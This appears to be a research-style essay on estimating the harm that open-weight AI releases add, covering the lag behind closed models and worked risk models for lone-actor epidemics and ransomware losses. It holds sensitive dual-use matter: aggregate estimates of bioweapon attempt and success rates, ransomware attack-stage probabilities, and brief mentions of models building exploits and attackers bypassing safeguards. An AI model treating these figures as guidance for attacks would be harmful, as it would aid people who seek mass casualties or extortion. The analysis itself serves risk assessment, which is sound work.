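Developers have released much stronger open models since then. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and Z.ai, also Chinese, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed over the summer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December.

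Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index of ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. For Ergo, the lag was 177 days. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for the best open models between January and May 2026.

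The lag in hacking is probably a little longer. AISI put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found no sign of a shorter lag with GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index. The two groups used different tests, so it's hard to tell whether the lag is still shrinking. All these figures count from the day a closed model became public, and developers may have had equally good private models earlier.

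A six-month lag matters more when closed models have just improved a lot, as they did in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong capabilities of this kind. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had fixed publicly but not yet on users' computers. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The gpt-oss result on hacking was reasonable for August 2025, but it can't be extended to these models.

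There is less evidence about biology. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and a model's refusals matter little once people can run their own copies. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. An analyst therefore can't use these evaluations to estimate how much GLM-5.2 or its successors add to the risk of an epidemic.

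### Small steps that add up

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with an earlier open model, GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building software attacks, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

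Evaluators can detect a step like this because they can run a model on the same task as often as they like. The resulting change in human attackers' success may be much smaller, and measuring it requires a trial with people.

Suppose that ten successive releases each raise the success rate in the fraud example by half a percentage point, from 2% to 7% in total. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a trial would need about 13,800 people per group to detect the first increase with 80% power, and about 39,500 to detect the last (author's calculations). No trial of ordinary size could detect any one of these increases, but together they add 500 successes and $50 million in losses every year. A trial comparing the tenth model with no AI would need only about 270 people per group to detect the total increase.

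The steps add up like this only if each model is more useful to attackers than any earlier model. Many open releases aren't, so counting them all would greatly exaggerate the total.

Counting only the harm that a developer's own release adds is correct for a single decision, but it fails when several developers do it at once. Withholding the tenth model would prevent $5 million a year in losses, and the other $45 million would happen anyway, so its developer might argue that it is answerable only for the $5 million. But suppose two companies are each about to release a model, and releasing either or both would raise attackers' success rate by half a point. Given the other's release, each company adds nothing, so both can truthfully announce that their marginal risk is zero, even though the two releases together cost victims another $5 million a year.

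The same thing happens more slowly in the "boiling frog" dynamic described earlier, where the baseline moves with every release. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

An assessment should compare the expected harm after a release with the expected harm from the best open model available today, and also with a fixed baseline, such as no AI or the open models of a particular date. The developer can use the first comparison for its own release decision. The second shows how much expected harm the whole series of releases has added, which matters most to governments because no single company controls the series. A fixed baseline becomes outdated as crime and defences change for other reasons, so analysts will have to re-estimate it occasionally. They should do so openly and keep the old comparison alongside the new one.

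Developers can also try to reduce how much their own releases add. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before publishing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Because GLM-5.3 is already available, this reduces harm only to the extent that the full model would have been more useful to attackers than GLM-5.3. Such measures may also do less than intended. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores.

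### How long a release goes on adding harm

Suppose that a closed model adds $5 million a year in losses until its developer withdraws it after two months. The total is about $800,000. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the analyst has to add up the harm over the years in which people use it:

$$\Delta H_{\text{total}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta H_t$$

Here $\Delta H_t$ is the harm the release adds in year $t$, and $T$ is the number of years until attackers would have had an equally useful open model anyway. If that takes four years, a release that adds $5 million of harm a year adds $20 million in total. If a rival would have released an equally useful model after three months, the total is $1.25 million. At the pace of 2026, a few months is often more realistic.

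Later models limit the harm attributable to any one release, but the losses continue. If the ten releases in the example came out six months apart, leaving out any one of them would lower attackers' success rate by half a point for six months, until the next model arrived, and would save $2.5 million. These savings total $25 million across all ten releases. But if none of the ten had come out, the saving over the five years would have been $137.5 million, because attackers benefit from one step in the first six months, two in the next six, and all ten by the end (author's calculations). No single developer could have prevented the remaining $112.5 million in losses, though all of them together could have.

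This calculation assumes that each developer would have reached the same level without the earlier releases. If later developers build on an open model, withholding it would also delay their models, so the open model's share of the harm is larger than $2.5 million.

Defences can also end the period over which the added harm is summed. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Once users have installed a fix, attackers with a later open model can't exploit that flaw. A delay of a few months can therefore prevent some harm permanently, but only where people use the time to fix vulnerabilities.

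### Losing sight of the users

A company that hosts an open model can still monitor and filter its customers' requests and ban users. As AISI points out, nobody can do any of this to an attacker who runs a private copy.

When developers release a model's weights, they lose the ability to block misuse of private copies, which the comparison with closed models already includes. They also lose information about the number of attempts, $A$. The developer of a closed model can count the accounts that ask for help with a fraud and see how many come back after a ban. This count includes false alarms and misses careful people, but it can serve as the recorded attempts $R$ in the earlier formula $A = R/d$. It doesn't include attackers who use a private copy of an open-weight model.

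Open models also make the records from closed services harder to interpret. If detected misuse of a closed model falls after a comparable open release, there may be fewer attackers, or they may have moved to the open model, which nobody monitors. If they moved, $d$ in the formula has fallen by an unknown amount.

This is a minor problem for fraud, since victims and the police still provide counts. It matters much more for attempts to start an epidemic. Righetti's estimates of people's willingness to try span a factor of about a hundred, and most attempts would fail without anyone noticing. A rise in the number of people asking an AI model for that kind of help would be one of the few early signs that the true rate is near the top of the range. Observers become less likely to see that rise as open models become more useful to such people.

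## A worked estimate for an epidemic started by one person

Righetti's model of lone-wolf epidemics multiplies six factors for each of the three groups (wet-lab biology PhDs, STEM bachelors and everyone else) and adds the results. In the notation used so far,

$$\text{deaths per year}=\sum_g N_g\,w_g\,\underbrace{(L_g\,O_g\,E)}_{p_g}\,D$$

As before, $N_g$ is the number of potential attackers in a group and $w_g$ is their willingness rate. The success probability has three parts. $L_g$ is the chance of making the virus in a laboratory, $O_g$ is the chance that someone who can do that also completes every step outside the laboratory, and $E$ is the chance that the released virus kills at least 10,000 people. $D$ is the average number of deaths if it does. The degree counts, past cases and surveys described earlier supply the first four factors, leaving $E$ and $D$ to estimate.

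### From a release to an epidemic

Many viruses that a person could make and release would infect a few people and die out. Righetti puts $E$ at about 20%, with a 90% range from 10% to 40%. Righetti bases this on three guesses: a 40% chance that any known virus design could start an epidemic today, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then takes off. Their product is 16%, so the 20% is rounded up. Much of the estimate comes from private conversations with experts, and Righetti withholds the details because they could help an attacker.

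The 40% is the chance that a suitable design exists at all. Unlike the other probabilities in the estimate, it concerns a single fact shared by all attackers. If no suitable design exists, they all fail, however good their AI model is. If one does, each attempt is two and a half times as likely to succeed as the average suggests. Experts and forecasters surveyed on this question split into two camps, and no trial with novices can show which camp is right.

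Nobody has ever deliberately started an epidemic on this scale, so the number of deaths has to be estimated from natural epidemics. Two studies of past epidemics imply averages of 1.5 million and 2.2 million deaths a year, for one to three years. A study of twentieth-century influenza pandemics implies about 20 million deaths per pandemic. These averages depend heavily on rare catastrophes. Without the influenza study, most of the estimates that Righetti compares are between 1 and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Also excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

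Righetti uses an estimate of 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. Using natural epidemics as a guide could make this estimate too high or too low, because an attacker might settle for whatever is easiest to make but would be unlikely to choose the mildest virus available.

### The baseline

The table multiplies Righetti's central values for a world without substantial help from AI.

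| Baseline (products are author's calculations) | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential attackers | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Success in the laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% | |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% | |
| People who could do both | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,000 |
| Willingness per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
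| Expected releases per year | 0.0060 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 | 0.0081 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| Expected deaths per year | 3,000 | 780 | 260 | about 4,000 |

Righetti instead draws each factor at random from its range 100,000 times, and reports 89,000 capable people, a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic and 2,000 deaths a year. The annual chance is almost the same as in the table. The death estimates differ by a factor of two because 2,000 is the median of the simulated results, which is lower than the average when a few results are enormous.

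The third row must contain success rates, although Righetti's summary table labels it as the share of attackers who would be "caught or stopped". If that table's figures of 67%, 33% and 33% were failure rates, 278,000 people would be capable, three times as many as Righetti reports. The estimate for the AI scenario below would then be 2.4% a year instead of about 1% (author's calculations).

The willingness rates imply only two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, and about one attempt in 1,600 starts an epidemic. People without a relevant degree make most of the attempts but account for only 6% of the risk, while biology PhDs make about 2% of the attempts and account for three-quarters of the risk. Doubling the rate of attempts by people without a relevant degree would add two attempts and 260 expected deaths a year. Doubling the PhDs' rate would add one attempt every 22 years and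 3,000 expected deaths a year.

In this estimate, the total expected harm is large because one epidemic kills millions of people, not because there are many attackers. The total changes most when someone who is willing to attack also becomes able to.

### The scenario with substantial help from AI

Righetti defines the AI scenario by the results of two imagined trials. In one, 100 people with STEM degrees have three months and $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza, and AI raises the share who succeed by ten percentage points over a control group with the internet and AI models roughly as good as the best of 2023. In the other, STEM graduates have two weeks to write an attack plan with AI, and judges appointed by the US national security community give the plans an average of 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". Teams using only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND study.

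| AI scenario (products are author's calculations) | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the laboratory | 40% | 11% | 1% | |
| People who could do both | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| Willingness per million per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | |
| Expected releases per year | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.24% | 0.69% | 0.21% | 1.1% |
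| Expected deaths per year | 6,000 | 17,000 | 5,000 | about 28,000 |

Righetti's simulations give 981,000 capable people, a 1.05% annual chance of an epidemic (rounded to 1.0% in the headline result) and 14,000 deaths a year. The death figure is again about half of what the central values imply. In both the simulations and the central-value calculation, AI multiplies the risk and the deaths by seven. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of about $8.75 million per life.

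The annual chance of an epidemic rises by 0.97 percentage points. A trial of the kind described would measure only part of this increase. The table below shows how much each cause contributes.

| Change in the AI scenario (author's calculations) | Added annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| STEM bachelors' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.31 points |
| STEM bachelors also become twice as willing | 0.34 points |
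| Others succeed ten times as often and become twice as willing | 0.20 points |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.12 points |

About a third of the added risk comes from the uplift that defines the scenario. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions about how that uplift would change people's willingness to attempt an attack and how much AI would help the other two groups. These assumptions are reasonable, since a model that can teach a physics graduate virology would presumably be of some use to a virologist, but no data support them. The planning trial doesn't affect the estimate, because Righetti leaves the chance of success outside the laboratory unchanged.

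The 11% is also probably too high, because most attackers would give up within three months. Replacing it with the 4% calculated earlier lowers the annual chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario from 1.1% to 0.7% (author's calculation).

In Righetti's estimate, raising only STEM graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, left total deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their willingness, to one per million, left the total below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000.

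The severity of the epidemic matters at least as much. In another scenario, AI or some other technology also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%. But the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million, and Righetti's estimate rises from 14,000 to 52,000 deaths a year.

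### What one percentage point does

Ten points is a large uplift. To see what a small one does, suppose that a model raises laboratory success among STEM graduates from 1% to 2% and changes nothing else. The number of newly capable people is

$$20{,}000{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.26 = 52{,}000$$

At a willingness of 0.03 per million, and with a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, the added risk is

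$$52{,}000\times\frac{0.03}{1{,}000{,}000}\times 0.2\approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03% a year. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 780 expected deaths a year (author's calculations). On average, the model would cause one additional epidemic every 3,200 years.

If the model also doubles these people's willingness, the added deaths triple to about 2,300 a year. Three effects each add 780 deaths: higher success, greater willingness among the 52,000 graduates who were already capable, and greater willingness among the 52,000 whom the model made capable.

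A trial would need about 2,300 people per group to detect this rise reliably, so even a good study of the model would most likely report no significant uplift. The claim about small increments holds to the extent that an effect too small for such a study to detect can add hundreds of expected deaths a year.

It is unclear whether any existing model provides a full percentage point of uplift. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gave a pooled ratio of 1.42. If that applied to STEM graduates who start from 1%, the uplift would be 0.42 points and the added deaths about 330 a year. The ratio's interval, 0.74 to 2.62, corresponds to a range from 200 fewer deaths a year to 1,260 more (author's calculations). Newer models may well provide more uplift.

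The estimate of 780 is also no more reliable than the willingness rate it uses. At the much lower rate of one in a billion from Righetti's appendix, one point of uplift adds 26 deaths a year.

Releasing the model with open weights adds about 200 expected deaths in total if a rival would have released an equally useful one three months later, and 7,800 if no rival would have done so for ten years.

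### Where the reviewers disagreed

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Righetti chose experts with differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The suggested time for the work was about five hours. Reviewers gave a range for every factor, saw the result the model calculated from their ranges, and could then replace it with a final judgment. Afterwards they saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

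| Median estimates | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, AI scenario | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Deaths per year, AI scenario | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| 90% range of deaths, AI scenario | 1,200–305,000 | 550–250,000 | 500–550,000 |

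The experts' figures look odd because AI triples the risk but raises deaths by only 40%. This can happen when each figure is the median of answers to a separate question, since the expert who gives the median answer to one question may not give the median answer to another.

The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti about how many people would be capable without AI, but expected AI to increase that number less. The median expert thought that 75,000 people are capable today, close to Righetti's 89,000, but that AI would raise the number to 350,000 rather than 981,000. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Another thought that the cost of equipment and materials would limit the increase.

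This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers and arguments before giving their own estimates, and people who see a number first tend to stay near it. The reviewers also disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. On several factors, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the risk of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

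Some of the disagreements could change the conclusion. Righetti assumes that whoever makes a virus, it is equally likely to cause an epidemic once released, and the epidemic would kill the same number of people. Both groups of reviewers thought the chance of an epidemic would depend on the attacker's training. One reviewer expected molecular biologists with PhDs to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as people with STEM bachelor's degrees. If an attack by a STEM graduate did a hundredth of the harm Righetti assumes, a point of uplift in that group would add about eight expected deaths a year instead of 780. Nearly all the danger would then come from the people who need the least help from AI. A factor of 100 seems extreme for people who have all managed to make and release a working virus, but some difference is likely, and Righetti's model doesn't include one.

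Reviewers also disagreed about whether scientists are more or less willing than other people to attempt an attack. Four thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, for example because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. Righetti agrees with the two and assumes that PhDs are ten times as willing as STEM graduates. If the two groups were equally willing, the baseline risk would fall by two-thirds, to 0.05% a year, but the risk in the AI scenario would barely change, at 0.9% (author's calculations). AI would then multiply the risk by 17 rather than seven. Anyone who thinks biologists are especially unlikely to attack should therefore expect a lower risk at present but a larger relative increase from AI.

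The median superforecaster put willingness about three times higher than Righetti did, which would triple the estimate of 780 deaths. Three reviewers declined to raise willingness in the AI scenario, and one of them called any increase too speculative. That objection is fair, and the assumed increase contributes at least a third of the added risk.

### A survey of people who had not seen the model

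In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarised the larger survey that Righetti had used for several factors. The survey's participants, who had not seen Righetti's estimates, predicted the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
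| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.3% figure is twice Righetti's baseline, partly because it includes laboratory accidents. The higher threshold of 100,000 deaths makes little difference, since 100,000 is also the bottom of Righetti's 90% range for deaths.

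The 1.5% deserves less weight than the other figures. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the forecast is taken literally, the risk had already risen fivefold by then. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed their panel, its median forecast for a very similar outbreak was only 0.3%, even before the panelists saw the results of the laboratory trial. Participants in the first survey probably assumed that a model that could pass the test would have much broader abilities than passing requires.

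Under the safeguards in the last row, developers of the most capable models would have to keep the weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, almost back to the baseline. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that means about 21,000 fewer expected deaths a year (author's calculation).

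Closing the weights could account for at most the full 0.85 points in this scenario, and its true share may be much smaller. Screening DNA orders obstructs attackers whichever model they use, so it would still prevent some attacks if open-weight models were widespread.

Parry and colleagues also provide a check on how strongly Righetti's model ties risk to uplift. They asked their panel to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success only about doubled the forecast risk. In Righetti's model, the annual risk also doubles, from 0.16% to 0.33%, if everyone except the biology PhDs succeeds five times as often in the laboratory and willingness stays the same (author's calculation). The increase is no larger because the PhDs account for most of the baseline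 risk, and help for novices doesn't change their part. For a trial in which half of the novices succeed, the panel's median was 1.3%, about four times the forecast for a trial in which 5% do. In the model, the risk rises to a little over three times its baseline. Righetti's link between uplift and risk is therefore close to the panel's, though the forecasters could share a mistake.

### The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

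Estimates for open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons go as high as about 100,000 expected deaths a year. The figure is the difference between a world where anyone can download such models and one where they exist only as closed models with good safeguards, so it does not measure what one more release would add.

The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year starts from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, and assumes that open models at this level would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 with pandemics of that size requires an increase of about 0.33 points, or one additional pandemic every 300 years. Pandemics worse than COVID-19, or one attack inspiring others, may account for some of the difference.

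An increase of 0.33 percentage points is about a third of the 0.97 points in Righetti's AI scenario. The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is still four times the 24,000 that Righetti's central values add, because it is based on 12 times as many deaths per epidemic. If each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, 100,000 deaths a year would require an added annual risk of four percentage points, or one additional epidemic every 25 years. That increase is well above the medians of both the reviewers and the survey.

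Thirty million deaths seems too many for the average attack by an amateur. It is three times the upper end of Righetti's 90% range, and few epidemics in history have killed so many people. The survey's participants, especially the experts, also thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical record of natural ones implies. But 2.5 million could be too low if attackers gain access to worse viruses than nature usually produces. Better measurements of uplift would not narrow this disagreement, because it is about what happens after an attacker succeeds.

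## A worked estimate for cybercrime by many attackers

Ransomware gangs and online fraudsters succeed every day, so estimates of the harm from cybercrime can start from real losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how much AI adds to the losses from nine kinds of cyber attack. The project was led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It uses the general formula, with attempts split into two factors:

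$$\text{loss per year}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{success probability}\times\text{damage per success}$$

The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing (sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) to espionage by a leading state. Each specifies a type of attacker, target and method. The baseline is a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI, so the results measure what all AI adds together. One open-weight release would add only part of that.

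### Ransomware against smaller firms

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. In the scenario Murray and colleagues document most fully, gangs of about ten people rent ransomware from a larger criminal operator and attack firms with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software flaws. The gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it.

Nobody keeps a register of such gangs, so their number has to be estimated in steps. Murray and colleagues assume that eight operators have about 700 affiliates, the gangs and individuals who carry out the attacks. LockBit, once the largest operator, had about 190 affiliates. Murray and colleagues then assume that 200 of the 700 are ten-person gangs and that 40% of those gangs target firms of this size. Of the gangs that do, they assume that 40% both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of this smaller group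 get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a range from one to 40.

An attack has nine steps that can fail. For example, attackers have a 60% chance of getting in and a 65% chance of spreading to other machines. Multiplying all nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. Each success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims also pay a ransom, averaging $550,000, which adds $165,000 to the average damage.

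| Most likely values | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success probability | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Successes per year | 128 | 282 | 623 |
| Loss per year | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

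The success probabilities, damage and totals in the two AI columns are the author's calculations, made by multiplying the most likely values, as in the baseline. AI raises the loss 2.5-fold in the middle column and almost sixfold in the last. Most of the 2.5-fold increase comes from a higher probability of success, although AI doesn't help much at any single step. The largest gain is in running malicious code on the victim's machines, where the probability of success rises from 50% to 61%.

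Murray and colleagues also ran a simulation, as Righetti did. With the AI of October 2025, the most likely total was $103 million, and the 90% range ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Comparing the $103 million with the baseline of $102 million understates AI's effect, because the simulated totals are so skewed that the most likely one is well below both their average and the product of the most likely factors.

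The number of attempts is especially uncertain, because gangs don't publish their failures. Murray and colleagues estimate 150 attempts a year from the working time an attack takes, 350 from known successes, and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They settle on 200. To get 350, they assume three or four successes per person per year, but several of the underlying records count successes per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole gang. The baseline loss would be $280 million at 35 successes per gang and $28 million at 3.5 (author's calculations).

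"Attempt" also has to mean the same thing in every factor. Murray and colleagues' 6.4% success rate applies to attempts that begin only when a gang tries to exploit a known weakness in a particular firm. One source they cite reports 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, but that figure probably includes every blocked email or scan. Multiplying it by 6.4% would give more than 31 million successful attacks.

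### How experts connected test scores to crime

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them. For each factor, the researchers chose five tasks from one benchmark. For each task, they asked experts what the factor would be if criminals had an AI that could solve that task and every easier one.

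Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and they assessed only ransomware against smaller firms. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks, and give a best guess, a plausible range and a level of confidence for each. They then discussed their answers at an online workshop and made a second round of estimates.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. Some experts thought AI would bring in new gangs, while others said the main barrier was being accepted as an affiliate, for which LockBit had required a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could save gangs a lot of technical work, but some experts doubted that the gangs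 would risk the attention that many more attacks would bring.

Some of the links between benchmarks and factors are weak. The evidence for ransom payments, for instance, comes from Cybench, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that solving its puzzles probably has little to do with how much a victim pays. One expert also gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

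The values in the two AI columns come from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five security professionals, because human experts would have needed weeks or months for each scenario. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates gave a much larger increase in total loss, in places more than ten times as large. Only simulated experts estimated AI's effect in the other eight scenarios, so those estimates may be too low as well.

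### Results across the nine scenarios

The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The estimates fell for ransomware against large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a few very large values. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

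No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker never contributed the most, while each other factor mattered a lot in some scenarios and little in others. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

The benchmark scores are also out of date. The best models the researchers could find had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks tested and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The public BountyBench results were already behind the newest models. Since then, open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 have built working attacks on real browsers. The last column of the table may now be closer to what criminals can use, but nobody has repeated the study with 2026 models.

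### Four modest gains

The total can double without a large change in any factor. If AI raises each of the four factors 1.2-fold, the annual loss rises by

$$1.2\times1.2\times1.2\times1.2\approx2.07$$

Losses rise from the baseline of $102 million to about $212 million. A study that measured only the success rate would need about 6,300 people per group to detect its rise from 6.4% to 7.7%, by the sample-size formula used earlier. Even if the study measured that rise perfectly, the rise would account for only about $20 million of the $110 million in added losses. The other three gains would add about $20 million each on their own, and the interactions among all four would add about $28 million (author's calculations).

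In the table's middle column, AI adds $156 million a year. An open-weight release that gave gangs all of that help three months early would add $39 million. It would add less if the gangs could already get the same help by bypassing a closed model's safeguards, as Murray and colleagues think determined attackers usually can.

### What recorded crime can show

Yearly totals for frequent crimes are fairly steady, as in the invented fraud example, so a rise from 128 successes to 282 would be obvious in good records. Murray and colleagues similarly note in their companion paper on methods that if a model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded harm doesn't change, analysts know they need to review the model.

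One large campaign can still distort the count of victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) attributes about 390 victims in early 2025 to a single campaign by the group Cl0p, compared with 1,894 for all other groups that quarter. Excluding Cl0p, the number of victims rose by only 5.3% over the following year.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $20.877 billion in 2025, the latest year with official American figures. That was 26% more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, so the average loss per complaint rose by about 7%. But complaints were already increasing before criminals had useful AI. ASIS International's *Half of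 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* puts the 2015 total at 288,000, which implies average growth of 13% a year since then.

The FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in 2025. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports more than 22,000 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The average loss was about $40,000, almost the same as for all cyber-enabled fraud (author's calculations), so these figures don't suggest that AI increases the loss from a successful fraud. They also can't show whether AI makes success more likely, because people who weren't fooled rarely file a complaint.

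The $893 million also doesn't measure how much AI added to losses. The FBI says the figure may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI. But fraudsters would have committed some of these crimes without AI, so part of the figure belongs in the baseline.

Most victims of online crime never report it. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The Federation's estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure. These estimates correct for under-reporting, but they provide no new evidence about AI's share.

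The FBI's figures for ransomware losses are far too low to use as a total. Matishak (*FBI*) reports 3,611 complaints and just over $32 million in losses for 2025, up from 3,156 complaints and $12 million the year before. That is about $9,000 per complaint, compared with $815,000 per successful attack in the SaferAI model. Security Point Break (2026) explains that many victims leave downtime and recovery costs out of the losses they report, and these costs make up four-fifths of the damage in the model.

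Payments provide a better check. Murray and colleagues calculate that if all of the roughly 3,000 affiliates earned as much as those in the ten gangs they considered, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis initially counted $813 million for 2024. The two figures agree reasonably well, but comparing them tests only the ransom part of the estimate.

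The same records do not yet show the increase that the model associates with AI. With the AI of October 2025, the ransoms in the scenario would nearly triple (author's calculation). The Record reports that Chainalysis counted about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expects that to reach $900 million as it identifies more of them. Its figure for 2024 has already risen to $892 million, so payments were roughly flat. Payments in 2026 will be a fairer test than those in 2025, because that AI was available only at the end of 2025 and gangs need time to adopt new tools.

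The number of attacks seems to have risen while payments did not. According to The Record, ransomware groups claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, but only 28% of victims paid, a record low. Some of this increase may not be real, because gangs mostly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so their lists get longer when fewer victims pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the payment rate fell from 63% to 29%. If gangs listed every victim who refused and nobody else, that fall would nearly double the number of names even if the number of attacks stayed the same (author's calculation).

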